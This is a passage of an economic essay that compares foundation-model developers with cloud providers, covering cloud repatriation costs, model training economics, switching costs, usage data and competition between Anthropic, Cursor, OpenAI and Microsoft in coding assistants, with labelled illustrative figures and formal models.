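Two years before the 262-company study, Andreessen Horowitz published a much less favorable account of the cloud, *The Cost of Cloud, a Trillion Dollar Paradox* (Wang and Casado, 2021). It begins by praising the cloud for supplying machines immediately and in exactly the quantity a business needs. It then criticizes the cloud's effect on a company that has grown large, when growth has slowed and the cloud bill is reducing its margin. Wang and Casado wrote that a company would be crazy not to start in the cloud, but also that "you're crazy if you stay on it" (quoted in Channel Futures' *Contrary View*).

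Wang and Casado examined the financial reports of 50 listed software companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloud costs ignite fresh debate in tech community* (2021). They concluded that the cloud could double a large company's infrastructure costs, and that the 50 companies had lost about $100 billion of market value as a result. They estimated that the loss for listed companies more widely was as much as half a trillion dollars.

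The estimate is so large because investors value a company at a multiple of its profit. Suppose a software company pays a cloud provider $40 million a year, has a gross profit of $200 million after that expense, and is valued at 25 times gross profit, or $5 billion. If it could run its own machines for $20 million a year, its gross profit would rise to $220 million and its market value would rise by $500 million, to $5.5 billion.

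| Invented figures | In the cloud | Own machines, same growth | Own machines, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of machines | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Gross profit | $200 million | $220 million | $220 million |
| Multiple investors pay | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| Market value | $5.0 billion | $5.5 billion | $4.8 billion |

The last column shows the main objection. CIO Africa's *The Wrong Way To Think About IT* argued that a company should choose whichever arrangement leaves it most able to invest in growth. Investors pay 25 times gross profit because they expect the company to grow. If its best engineers spend two years building data centres instead of new features, growth may slow and the multiple may fall. In this example, the move lowers the company's value if the multiple falls below about 22.7, which isn't a large drop for a software company. Wang and Casado could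 reply that their advice was for companies whose growth had already slowed, but those companies usually have lower multiples, so each dollar they save adds less to their value.

AWS's accounts give another reason to doubt that most companies could halve their bills. AWS currently keeps an average of about $39 of every $100 customers pay it as operating profit. A customer that ran the same machines at the same cost would save that $39, but it would have to pay for buildings and servers up front, and its investors would expect a return on that money. To save $50, it would have to run the machines more cheaply than Amazon does, or avoid some of Amazon's other costs, such as salespeople and the development of services it doesn't use. Some customers can do this, especially if they mostly buy services on which AWS earns more than its average margin. Nutanix quotes one of its own people saying that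 customers reported the cloud cost six times as much, but Nutanix sells software for companies that run their own data centres.

Dropbox, the file storage company, is the usual example of a successful move off the cloud. The move saved it nearly $75 million over two years, and its gross margin rose from 33% to 67%, according to *Cloud Economics Are Not What They Seem*. But most of that rise must have come from elsewhere, such as growth in paying customers. Dropbox's revenue passed $1 billion in 2017, so even if the whole $75 million had been saved in a single year, it would have added less than eight of those 34 percentage points. Dropbox was also unusually well suited to owning machines, because it stores a huge and fairly steady quantity of files.

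Wang and Casado, quoted in The Stack, predicted that the tension would end when cloud providers either "give up margin" or "give up workloads". By late 2026 AWS as a whole had done neither. Its operating margin had risen by about four percentage points in a year, from roughly 35%, and its sales were growing faster than at any time in nearly five years. This is a poor test of the prediction, because demand for AI could easily hide a steady loss of older workloads to customers' own data centres.

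Snowflake is less free to leave the public cloud than Dropbox was. Its customers keep much of their other data on AWS or Azure and want their data warehouse nearby, and many of them buy Snowflake through AWS Marketplace. If Snowflake moved to its own data centres, it might get cheaper machines but would lose much of this convenience, along with AWS's help with sales. Its managers seem to have decided that the cloud providers' fees are worth paying, since in 2026 they signed the two largest cloud contracts in the company's history.

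## In what ways is a foundation model like a cloud, and in what ways is it not?

A company that builds a legal assistant on Claude deals with Anthropic much as Snowflake deals with AWS. It rents a general-purpose service, pays for what it uses, and may later find its supplier selling a similar product. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described Anthropic as mainly a platform company and compared it to the clouds. He said a platform also sells its own products because a supplier that never deals with end users has trouble knowing what to improve, and because many traditional companies find it hard to build on a raw interface.

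The host, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, recalled that pundits dismissed the cloud as a commodity until Amazon published AWS's results separately in 2015 and showed how good a business it was. Amodei thinks models are even harder to commoditise than clouds, because clouds are "much less differentiated". He has an interest in this view, though Anthropic rents from more than one cloud and can compare them.

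### The cost of staying in the business

Cloud providers and model developers both spend huge sums before they can charge anyone. In an example Amodei gave with round numbers, a developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. But in 2024 the developer also spends $1 billion training the next model. That model brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the developer spends $10 billion on a third.

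| Amodei's example | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from last year's model | $0 | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of training next year's model | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Company's result | −$100 million | −$800 million | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year, even though each finished model earns twice what it cost to train. Amodei suggested treating each model as a separate company. The first would then make a profit of $100 million and the second a profit of $1 billion. The losses end when models stop getting more expensive. If every later model cost $10 billion and earned $20 billion, the developer would make a profit of $10 billion a year. Amodei conceded that a developer might spend too much by paying for one very large model just as models stopped improving.

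His example leaves out the cost of running the models, as he acknowledged. When revenue is twice the training cost, a developer needs a gross margin of at least 50% to recover it. At a margin of 30%, the first model would recover only $60 million of its $100 million training cost.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested Amodei's idea on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They had no accounts for individual models, so they estimated the revenue and costs of everything OpenAI sold in those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion. The computing needed to serve users, including free ChatGPT users, cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the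 $5 billion, but OpenAI replaced it after four. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it.

The $5 billion is only a rough measure of what GPT-5 cost, because some of the research will have helped later models and some earlier research helped GPT-5. A deeper problem with Amodei's accounting is that the next model isn't really optional. He compared model developers to drug companies, but a drug company that stopped all its research could keep selling its patented drugs for years, while a model developer that stopped training would soon have nothing competitive to sell. Part of the cost of each new model is therefore closer to upkeep than to investment.

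The LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* argues, more hopefully, that a developer with a 50% gross margin can use half its computing power to serve customers, and the revenue will also pay for the other half, used for research. This fails while the developer is growing very fast. Suppose it will need three times as much computing next year, and half of that will go to serving customers. To do as much research now as it will do serving then, it would need one and a half times all the computing it has today for research alone.

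A cloud provider's investments last longer than a model developer's. Cloud companies usually spread the cost of a server over five or six years, and the buildings last for decades. As Collison pointed out, they can also add data centres steadily, whereas models come in distinct generations. Model prices have also fallen much faster. The price of Amazon's basic machine fell by only 15% between 2006 and 2011. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000 in about two years.

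AI is making the cloud business a little more like this. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he didn't want to get stuck with a huge number of AI chips from one generation, because later generations would need different power and cooling. *Nadella's truth*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes his remarks at length. Still, a model developer may have only months to recover its costs, which gives it a stronger reason than AWS had to look for extra revenue in its customers' markets.

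### How hard it is to leave

A company that wants to move its data warehouse to another cloud has to copy the data first. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, takes more than nine days over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The rest of the move is probably harder, because engineers have to recreate the permissions, rewrite queries that depend on the old system and redirect every program that reads the data. The company may also run and pay for both warehouses until the results match.

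A model doesn't need to keep anything between requests. The application sends its instructions and documents each time, so in principle it can send the next request to a different model. OpenRouter, a model gateway, gives customers access to hundreds of models through one interface and can switch to a backup if the first choice fails. It charges 5.5% on the credits customers buy. By contrast, Snowflake spent years making its product work the same way on three clouds.

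Changing models still takes work because developers adjust their prompts, the written instructions sent with each request, until a particular model gives good answers. Another model may respond to the same prompt quite differently. Amodei compared this to two chefs who can't reproduce each other's cakes. Collison added that a company might prefer one model's customer service answers without knowing why.

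Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Developers such as OpenAI keep their models' parameters secret, so the customer can't move the tuned version off the developer's machines, but it does keep the examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Thomson Reuters spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions to tune a model for its legal assistant. Thomson Reuters could presumably use most of that work to tune a rival developer's model, if the first developer's terms allowed it.

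Agents, products in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps, are probably the hardest to move to another model. The model has to choose the right tools in the right order, and one early mistake can spoil every later step. Microsoft lets users of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, choose their model from a menu. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, told Nadella in 2026 that he had heard the models were harder to swap than the menu makes it seem (*An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*).

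A good set of tests makes it easier to switch models. A company with 2,000 real requests and answers approved by its experts can try a new model on them overnight. Without such tests, it has to judge by impression or wait for customers to complain. Nadella told Thompson that private tests may be "the most important IP a firm creates", because they let the firm compare every model and switch to the best one.

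Suppose the company spending $50,000 a month finds an equally good model that is 30% cheaper. Switching would save it $15,000 a month. If rewriting the prompts and repeating the tests costs $60,000, the company breaks even after four months. But its current supplier might match the price in three months, or a third developer might release a better model, and then the switch would have lost money. So rapid progress gives companies more reasons to switch but makes each switch less likely to pay off.

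### What customers actually do

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an early study of OpenRouter's data, found that new models gained users quickly, that their use levelled off within weeks, and that many applications used several models at once. The larger study by Demirer and colleagues, which replaced it, suggests that much of this use of several models was experimentation. The share of companies using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those companies sent over 90% of their work to a single model.

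These company-level figures seem to come from Microsoft Azure, where OpenAI's were the only widely used models at the time. A company could therefore count as using several models even if all of them were OpenAI's. OpenRouter's customers, by contrast, are mostly start-ups and developers who chose a service designed for switching, and nearly half of their recent use was for programming. On average, switching is probably harder than OpenRouter's data suggest and easier than Azure's suggest.

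On OpenRouter, the leading model usually lost first place within a few months. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed in February. The leading developer changed too. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's rose above 40% by midyear, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in August. In the cloud market, by contrast, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud have held the top three places for many years.

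But a new model doesn't always take customers from a competitor. When Anthropic released a new version of Sonnet, its mid-priced model, most of the demand came from people who had been using the previous one. A company that changes models every few months may therefore still be loyal to its supplier, much as a Snowflake customer might run on a newer Amazon machine every year without leaving AWS.

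Demirer and colleagues also compared companies that offer the same model and found that a 10% price cut raised use by only slightly more than 10%. That is a weak response for identical models, though some hosts are faster or more reliable than others. The estimate is based on day-to-day price changes, which many customers probably don't notice, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a supplier permanently doubled its prices.

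### Rivals, and models that anyone can run

Amodei expected three to six companies to keep building the most advanced models, because few others could afford to. That is about as concentrated as the cloud, but the leaders in AI change places more often. Demirer and colleagues tracked which model scored highest on an index of eight benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held first place for roughly a year. From about April 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and then Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro led briefly. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, then raised the top score sharply, and after that the lead changed more often and by smaller steps.

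Unlike cloud customers, customers of model developers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone with suitable machines can download and sell access to. In late 2025, at least ten companies on OpenRouter offered each of 14 such models, while most closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, had a single supplier. Open-weight models cost roughly 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Even so, their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose only to 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December.

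The cost of mistakes helps explain why customers would pay ten times as much for a closed model. Suppose an open-weight model completes 65% of a company's coding tasks at 10 cents per attempt, while a closed one completes 85% at $1 per attempt. A programmer has to repair each failure.

| Invented figures for 100 coding tasks | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $10 | $100 |
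| Failed tasks | 35 | 15 |
| Total if a repair costs $2 | $80 | $130 |
| Total if a repair costs $20 | $710 | $400 |

The open-weight model saves $90 in fees but leaves 20 more failures, so the closed model is cheaper overall if each repair costs more than $4.50, which pays for only a few minutes of a programmer's time. The open-weight model would probably be the better choice for work in which mistakes cost little, or in which a program can catch them and try again automatically.

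The usage data fit this explanation. On average, programmers on OpenRouter chose much more capable models than people who wanted translations or trivia, and even at the 90th percentile, tokens came from models well short of the best available. An application company that needs only a moderately good model therefore has dozens of suppliers and depends little on any one of them, while a company that needs the best model has perhaps three.

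A good free model takes customers from companies whose main business is selling models, but it helps cloud providers because its use increases demand for rented machines. Demirer and colleagues list models from Meta and DeepSeek among those available on Azure, where Microsoft can charge for running them, much as Amazon charged for running Elastic's free software.

In the same study, closed models' prices were much steadier than those of open-weight models. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and new versions often cost about as much as the weaker ones they replaced. But Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argued that model developers were subsidising their customers, and that investors would demand wider margins once OpenAI and Anthropic went public. If the cost of each token keeps falling, a developer could widen its margin without raising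 prices. If it doesn't, wider margins would mean higher prices, and application companies would find out how easily they can switch to another model.

### One supplier and two customers

Qian, Mehra and Liu built a mathematical model of what happens when application companies can't switch at all. One supplier sells a foundation model to two competing firms, which might both make legal assistants. The supplier charges t for each unit of tuning and r for each query that the firms' users send. Each firm decides how much tuning to buy, v, and then sets its product's price, p. The product's quality, q, is the quality of the untuned model plus v. The demand for firm 1's product is

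demand₁ = 1 − p₁ + q₁ + s × (p₂ − p₁) + g × (q₁ − q₂)

Here s measures how readily users move to the cheaper product, and g how readily they move to the better one. Preparing data for tuning costs the firm k × v², so each extra unit costs more than the last, and its profit is

profit₁ = (p₁ − r) × demand₁ − t × v₁ − k × v₁²

The supplier charges r per query and t per unit of tuning, and spends c × v² on computing to tune each firm's model. It sets both prices first, knowing how the firms will respond.

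The table below shows the solutions to these equations for one set of invented costs (k and c are both 1, and the untuned model's quality is 0). Profits are multiplied by 1,000 for easier reading. The firms don't compete in the first column, and either g or s is 0.5 in the others.

| Solved from the equations | No competition | Competition on quality | Competition on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's profit | 300 | 338 | 350 |
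| Two firms' combined profit | 140 | 125 | 135 |
| Benefit that users keep | 90 | 114 | 122 |

The supplier makes more than two-thirds of the profit in all three cases. When the firms compete on quality, each buys more tuning to stay ahead of the other, and the supplier raises its tuning price from 0.10 to 0.23. Qian and colleagues proved that stronger competition on quality always raises the supplier's profit and lowers the firms' profits, whatever the costs. The effects of price competition are less predictable. It can help the firms if the supplier cuts its prices enough to keep them buying, and it can hurt the supplier when competition on quality is already strong.

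Cheaper computing always benefits the supplier and the users in this model, but the firms can lose. If computing for tuning starts out expensive, a fall in its cost leads both firms to tune more, which raises their spending on data without giving either an advantage. Their improved products attract more queries, and the supplier may then charge more for each query.

These results depend on the supplier having no competitor. A second supplier with an equally good model could win both firms' business by charging slightly less, and the two suppliers would keep undercutting each other. The supplier in this analysis also pays nothing to answer queries, which overstates its profit, and doesn't sell its own legal assistant. Real model developers fall between this monopoly and perfect competition, and their position probably varies by task. A company that makes coding agents is closer to the monopoly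 case than one that translates product descriptions.

### When the supplier's product does the customer's job

A better model can do work that once required the software built on it. Faster EC2 machines ran Snowflake's queries sooner, but Snowflake's software still had to plan them. By contrast, an early legal product might have needed code to split a long contract into sections, send each one to the model, check its quotations against the original and combine the answers. A later model may be able to read the whole contract and check its own quotations, which would give customers less reason to pay for that code.

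The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Nadella on this in November 2025, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Patel imagined models that work alone for days instead of minutes. Such a model would in effect be a colleague, able to use any program a person can and to move a company's work from one program to another. Its developer might charge thousands of dollars for access. The "scaffolding", the software that guides a model and makes up for its weaknesses, would matter less as models improved. Patel asked why model developers wouldn't then take all the profit.

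Nadella replied that model developers may suffer a "winner's curse". In auctions, the term describes a bidder who wins by overestimating what the prize is worth. Nadella meant that a developer can do the hard work of building the best model and still be "one copy away" from its becoming a commodity. He expected a fairly capable open-weight model to always be available. A company with useful data and good scaffolding could train that model for its own purposes, or send each task to whichever model did it most cheaply, as GitHub Copilot's automatic setting already did. He would replace any developer that charged too much.

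Nadella also argued that AI workers would need much of what Microsoft already sells, because an agent has to store its files, prove its identity and leave a record of what it did. Patel objected that an agent as capable as a person could use ordinary software without any special connection to it. Nadella thought the agent would use fewer tokens, and so cost less, if it had direct access to the underlying tools.

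For developers to keep the profit, as Patel argues they will, models must be capable and one or two developers must stay well ahead of the rest. If five developers sold equally good AI workers, competition would push the price towards the cost of running them. Application companies might still lose their business, but most of the benefit would go to customers. Patel suggested that a lasting lead could come from models that learn on the job, because the most widely used one would learn from every workplace at once and keep pulling further ahead. Nadella conceded that this would be "game set match", but he doubted that one model could achieve it in every industry and country at the same time.

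Nadella's argument depends on there being good substitutes and on application companies being able to use them. These companies need data that the model developer doesn't have, the right to train on it, and scaffolding that stays valuable as models improve. Microsoft was unusually well placed because it had rights to use OpenAI's models for seven more years and was training its own, whereas a start-up with 20 employees has neither advantage. MBI Deep Dives, which leaned towards Nadella's view, pointed out how well that view suited Microsoft's position.

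The evidence from 2025 partly supports Nadella. No model stayed in front for long, and none led in every use on OpenRouter. This is bad for any single model, but a developer that keeps producing good ones can still do well. Customers often replaced one closed model with another from the same company rather than switch to open-weight models at a tenth of the price. Dylan Patel, an analyst who joined the interview, said that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose during 2025 from well below 40% to more than 60%, even as competition increased. Sevilla and colleagues give a lower projection from that December, around 40%, but neither figure suggests a commodity business yet.

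There is less evidence for Dwarkesh Patel's view, partly because there were few mature applications to observe. In the 2026 journal version of their study, quoted in the German blog post *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues judged that applications built on models "remain in their infancy" in all but a few industries. Models have become much better at long tasks since the interview, as Patel expected. But the leader changed frequently during 2025, with no sign of the runaway lead that his argument depends on.

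In 2026, Nadella told Thompson that he had first thought of models as interchangeable services that remember nothing, and then as something like databases, but that they were "really more than that". He wanted every company to build a system that keeps learning from the company's work, with private tests, a private training environment and its own trained parameters. Otherwise, what the company learned about its business might improve a supplier's model. He described a demonstration with the dairy company Land O'Lakes in which a model with 5 billion parameters produced the same result as one with 500 billion.

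Thompson pointed out that only Microsoft's own models allowed customization this deep, and Nadella agreed. A company that follows Nadella's advice may therefore replace its dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic with greater dependence on Microsoft. Microsoft's own products also raise some doubt about how easily models can be swapped. Nadella said that Copilot Cowork, an office agent that Microsoft had launched with Anthropic, could run on several developers' models and that his own copy mostly used OpenAI's. Thompson later found that Microsoft's documentation still listed only Anthropic's models.

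Nadella also credited Anthropic with changing the market for coding tools. Microsoft had begun with a product that completed a programmer's lines of code and later added chat. Then, he said, "Anthropic showed up with a model" that could work through a programming task in repeated steps, and GitHub Copilot had to catch up even though it had the customers and the surrounding software.

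## Do model developers compete with the applications built on their models?

Model developers sell products that compete with their own customers' products, most visibly in coding assistants, which write and correct software for programmers. The start-up Anysphere built its assistant, Cursor, on models it rented from Anthropic and others, much as Snowflake built its warehouse on Amazon's machines. Anthropic then released its own assistant, Claude Code. Cursor became part of SpaceX about 18 months later, whereas Snowflake is still independent 14 years after Amazon announced its own warehouse, Redshift.

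### How one assistant became a crowded market

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, began selling its coding assistant, Copilot, to the public in 2022. Copilot ran on models from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily. According to estimates that Dwarkesh Patel presented to Nadella in November 2025, Copilot was earning about $500 million a year at the end of 2024 and had no close competitor.

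Four MIT students founded Anysphere in 2022 and launched Cursor in March 2023 to improve on VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a June 2026 history of the company by the Chinese journalist 鲍, reports that Cursor had more than 40,000 customers in 2024 and passed $1 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2025. An employee quoted there recalled that fees from Cursor once made up 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue.

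That share is hard to reconcile with the two companies' revenues. Anthropic's revenue was about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025. Cursor's revenue grew tenfold in less than a year to $1 billion, so it must have been near $100 million then. Cursor would have had to spend four times its own revenue on Claude to account for even 40% of Anthropic's. The employee may have meant a brief period, or only part of Anthropic's sales. Still, Cursor was clearly a far more important customer to Anthropic than Snowflake has ever been to AWS.

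Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex that spring. Both can take on a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug, by reading the relevant files, changing them, running the tests and trying again if the tests fail. According to 鲍, Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's managers before Claude Code's launch that it was more of a research project than a serious commercial product. They may have believed it, but by the end of the year Claude Code was earning about as much as Cursor.

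| Assistant | Owner in December 2026 | Run-rate revenue, late 2025 | Latest 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | About $1 billion | – |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | About $1 billion | $2.5 billion (February) |
| Cursor | SpaceX | About $1 billion | $2.7 billion (June) |
| Codex | OpenAI | $0.7–0.8 billion | – |

The late-2025 figures are estimates from Dylan Patel's research firm, SemiAnalysis. He put the whole market, including smaller assistants such as Replit, at $5 billion to $6 billion, about ten times its size a year earlier. Copilot's revenue had roughly doubled, but its share had fallen from nearly all of the market to between 17% and 20%. The 2026 figures come from different months, and the market is growing too fast for them to show who is ahead now.

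Nadella was cheerful about the estimates, pointing out that Copilot still led the chart and had grown from 20 million to 26 million subscribers in a quarter. (At $1 billion a year, that is only about $38 per subscriber, so many must have been using a free version.) He added that programmers who use rival assistants still store their code on GitHub, so Microsoft benefits whichever assistant they choose. Dylan Patel replied that GitHub was growing by perhaps 10% to 20% a year, while the assistants had grown tenfold.

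### Who left Cursor for Claude Code

In February 2026 Claude Code's run-rate revenue was about $500 million higher than Cursor's, and programmers were announcing on social media that they had cancelled Cursor. But Cursor's revenue had doubled in three months, according to TechBriefly's *Cursor revenue run rate reaches 2 billion milestone* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Individual programmers had left for Claude Code and similar tools, while large companies, which accounted for about 60% of Cursor's revenue, had mostly stayed.

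Individual programmers can switch coding assistants very easily. Their files stay on the same computer whichever assistant they use, so trying Claude Code takes a few minutes, and they can keep using their current assistant alongside it. A large company has to review the new product's security, negotiate a contract and retrain its staff, so its decision is a little more like choosing a data warehouse.

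Cursor may not have lost much when individual customers left. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, estimated that in April 2026 Cursor made a gross profit on large corporate accounts but lost money on individual ones. It put Cursor just above break-even overall, after a long period in which direct costs exceeded revenue. These are an outsider's estimates, and Silicon Canals points out that Cursor's published run-rate figures don't show its gross margin or how much heavy use it was subsidising.

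### Anthropic stops supplying Windsurf

In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off another coding assistant, Windsurf, from its best models after learning that OpenAI was going to buy it. The host of Big Technology Podcast mentioned this to Amodei that July as one of several recent controversies, and Amodei didn't dispute it (*AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, 2025). OpenAI's purchase later fell through, and Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought what remained of Windsurf.

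Anthropic understandably didn't want to keep selling to Windsurf, because doing so would have helped its closest competitor offer a better coding product. AWS never faced quite this situation with Snowflake, which competed with Redshift but didn't belong to Microsoft or Google.

The decision also affected companies that had no plans to join OpenAI. Cursor's managers took it as evidence that Anthropic might do the same to them, according to 鲍. Similarly, Zhu and Liu found that sellers who had lost one product to Amazon cut back the rest of their range there. A supplier that cuts off one customer can therefore lose business from others, and that loss doesn't appear in the accounts for the customer it cut off.

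### Why a "platform company" sells its own products

In the Cheeky Pint interview, Amodei called Anthropic "a platform company first" and used coding to explain why it also wants direct contact with users. He said many models seem good at coding but aren't good in the ways that matter to working programmers. Anthropic learns from Claude Code where a model gets stuck on real projects. An outside company such as Cursor sees the same failures but has no obligation to share them.

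His other reason was that many traditional companies need a finished application, or at least a set of parts to build one from. He said such companies had taken to Claude Code, and that Anthropic was gradually turning its product for businesses into a "virtual co-worker".

"Platform first" was a fair description of Anthropic's revenue at the time. On Big Technology Podcast, Amodei confirmed that most of it came from selling access to models, though he wouldn't endorse CNBC's figure of 60% to 75%. He also told Collison that winning another $200 million from a coding start-up would take about a tenth of the effort of winning a US defence contract worth up to the same amount.

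But neither of his reasons limits how far Anthropic will go. A company that builds a product to learn from its users will learn more as the product gains users, so even if learning is its only motive, it is led towards a large business. Intel's internal organisation helped to reassure its partners, but Anthropic had nothing comparable to support its private assurance to Cursor.

Anthropic doesn't choose its markets by profit alone. Collison said he found it hard to imagine Claude for oil and gas exploration. Amodei agreed that Anthropic wasn't working on it, and said the company puts more effort into science and medicine than the immediate profits from them would justify. Anthropic may therefore be less likely to compete with application companies in fields that its leaders find dull.

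### What hosting a rival is worth to a model developer

The condition for hosting a rival, h > d × p, applies to model developers as well as clouds. For Anthropic and Cursor, h is what Anthropic earns from supplying a customer through Cursor, p is what it earns from selling that customer Claude Code, and d is the share of Cursor's customers who would buy Claude Code if Anthropic refused to supply Cursor.

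The biggest difference from the cloud is how much of customers' payments goes to the supplier. Snowflake's cloud providers seem to receive a modest part of what its customers pay. For much of Cursor's history, its direct costs, mostly model fees, were at least as large as its revenue. In the example below, the supplier keeps half of what the application company pays it. Running the model for a coding customer costs $45, and support for the supplier's own assistant costs another $5.

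| Invented figures per customer | Data warehouse on a cloud | Coding assistant on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Application or data platform pays supplier | $20 | $90 |
| Supplier's profit from hosting (h) | $10 | $45 |
| Supplier's profit from its own product (p) | $50 | $50 |
| Hosting pays if d is below | 20% | 90% |

On these figures, a model developer has much less reason than a cloud provider to refuse to supply a rival, because it already receives most of what the rival's customers pay. Anthropic would profit from refusing Cursor only if nine in ten of Cursor's customers moved to Claude Code, and Cursor could offer them an OpenAI model the same day.

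A model developer can lose h quickly. Snowflake would need years to leave AWS, but Cursor can send a request to a different model without its users moving anything. If Cursor sent 80% of its work to other models, Anthropic's profit per Cursor customer (h) would fall from $45 to $9. Anthropic would then profit from refusing to supply Cursor if just over 18% of Cursor's customers switched to Anthropic.

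Like AWS, Anthropic sells to a rival while competing with it. In this example, when a customer moves from Cursor to Claude Code, Anthropic's profit rises from $45 to $50 if Cursor was using only Claude, and from $9 to $50 if Cursor was sending most of the work to other developers' models. Much of Claude Code's financial value may therefore come from keeping customers whom Cursor could otherwise move to another developer's model. Redshift gave Amazon a different benefit, the profit on the software itself.

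Large model fees also make an application company vulnerable when the model developer cuts the price of its own competing product. Suppose Anthropic cuts the price of Claude Code from $100 to $80. It still makes $30 per customer. If Cursor matches the cut while paying $90 in fees, it loses $10 per customer. If Snowflake matched the same cut by Amazon, it would have $60 left after paying for its machines, which might still cover its staff. Sacra's estimate that Cursor lost money on individual programmers fits this pattern, though Cursor may also have chosen to lose money on them to grow faster.

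d depends on how good the supplier's model is compared with its rivals. When one developer is clearly ahead at coding, programmers will switch to whichever product offers its model, but when three developers are about equal, most users will stay with the assistant they know and choose another model from its menu. Since the lead changes often, d probably does too, and a supplier that cuts off a customer while its model is ahead may regret it a few months later.

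Selling model access to Windsurf, which OpenAI was about to own, would have brought Anthropic fees but also strengthened a direct competitor. If Anthropic expected the harm from a stronger competitor to exceed the fees, refusing made sense even if no Windsurf users moved to Claude Code.

### Cursor trains its own models and finds a buyer

Cursor responded by depending less on its suppliers. On 5 January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, told employees at a meeting they described as urgent that the company had to build its own models. The resulting models, Composer, started from Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amplifying, which tracks technology companies, reports that Cursor said over 85% of Composer 2.5, released in May, was its own work. It isn't clear what the percentage measures, but starting from Kimi spared Cursor the expense of training a model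 from scratch.

Two months before Truell's meeting, Nadella had predicted that companies with good scaffolding would do this, and he named Cursor as a likely example. Composer seems to have helped. Sacra attributes Cursor's small gross profit in April both to Composer and to sending more requests to cheaper models.

However, training competitive models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which Cursor didn't have. In April it agreed to use computers belonging to SpaceX, which also owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. The agreement let SpaceX buy Cursor for $60 billion and required it to pay Cursor $10 billion if it didn't. In June, days after listing its shares, SpaceX signed a binding all-stock deal for $60 billion (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The purchase closed in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

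Cursor (2026) told its customers that SpaceX's computers would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. SpaceX benefits too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had already said that Grok improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor's data.

Cursor was a great success for its founders and investors, selling for about 22 times its annual revenue, not far below the 27 times that investors paid for Databricks the same month. But because it was sold, Cursor is a poor example of an independent company prospering on a rival's platform. Snowflake needed a cloud contract to compete with Amazon, whereas Cursor's managers concluded that they needed their own models, and then a parent company that could pay for them.

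Cursor's results are now hard to separate from the rest of SpaceX's AI segment. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that the segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion in the third quarter. Cursor contributed, but SpaceX owned it for only about half the quarter. Even at the $6 billion annual rate it was forecasting for the end of 2026, Cursor would have added less than $800 million in that time. Most of the rise must have come from elsewhere in the segment, which also leases computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic. Cursor's parent is therefore now a supplier to the company that makes Claude Code.

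### When joining a model developer pays

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a merger between a model developer and an application company. The merged company pays no fee to use the model, so it has more reason to invest in adapting it for users. But in the paper's main case, the company also commits to that model, even if a newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt.

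Their mathematical model has two periods. In each, the application company decides how much quality, Q, to build into its product, and users use the product in proportion to its quality. Its profit in a period is

profit = (θ − w) × Q − c × Q² / e

Here θ is the revenue from each unit of use, w is the fee it pays the model developer, c sets the general cost of adaptation, and e measures how easy the model is to adapt. The profit is highest when

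Q = e × (θ − w) / (2 × c)

A merger cuts w to zero, which raises Q. The drawback comes in the second period, when a new developer offers a model at a low fee. If the application company stays with its first model, e grows at a rate k with what the company has learned from running that model. If it switches, it loses that experience but can reuse tools and documentation that the first developer made public.

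The table gives the results for one set of values that Xu and colleagues used in their charts (θ is 5, c is 1, and the first-period fee is 2.5). The separate companies' results are the same for all three values of k because in each case the application company switches to the newcomer and gets no benefit from its experience with the first model.

| Solved from the equations | Separate companies | Merged, k = 0.05 | Merged, k = 0.15 | Merged, k = 0.18 |
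|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in first period | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
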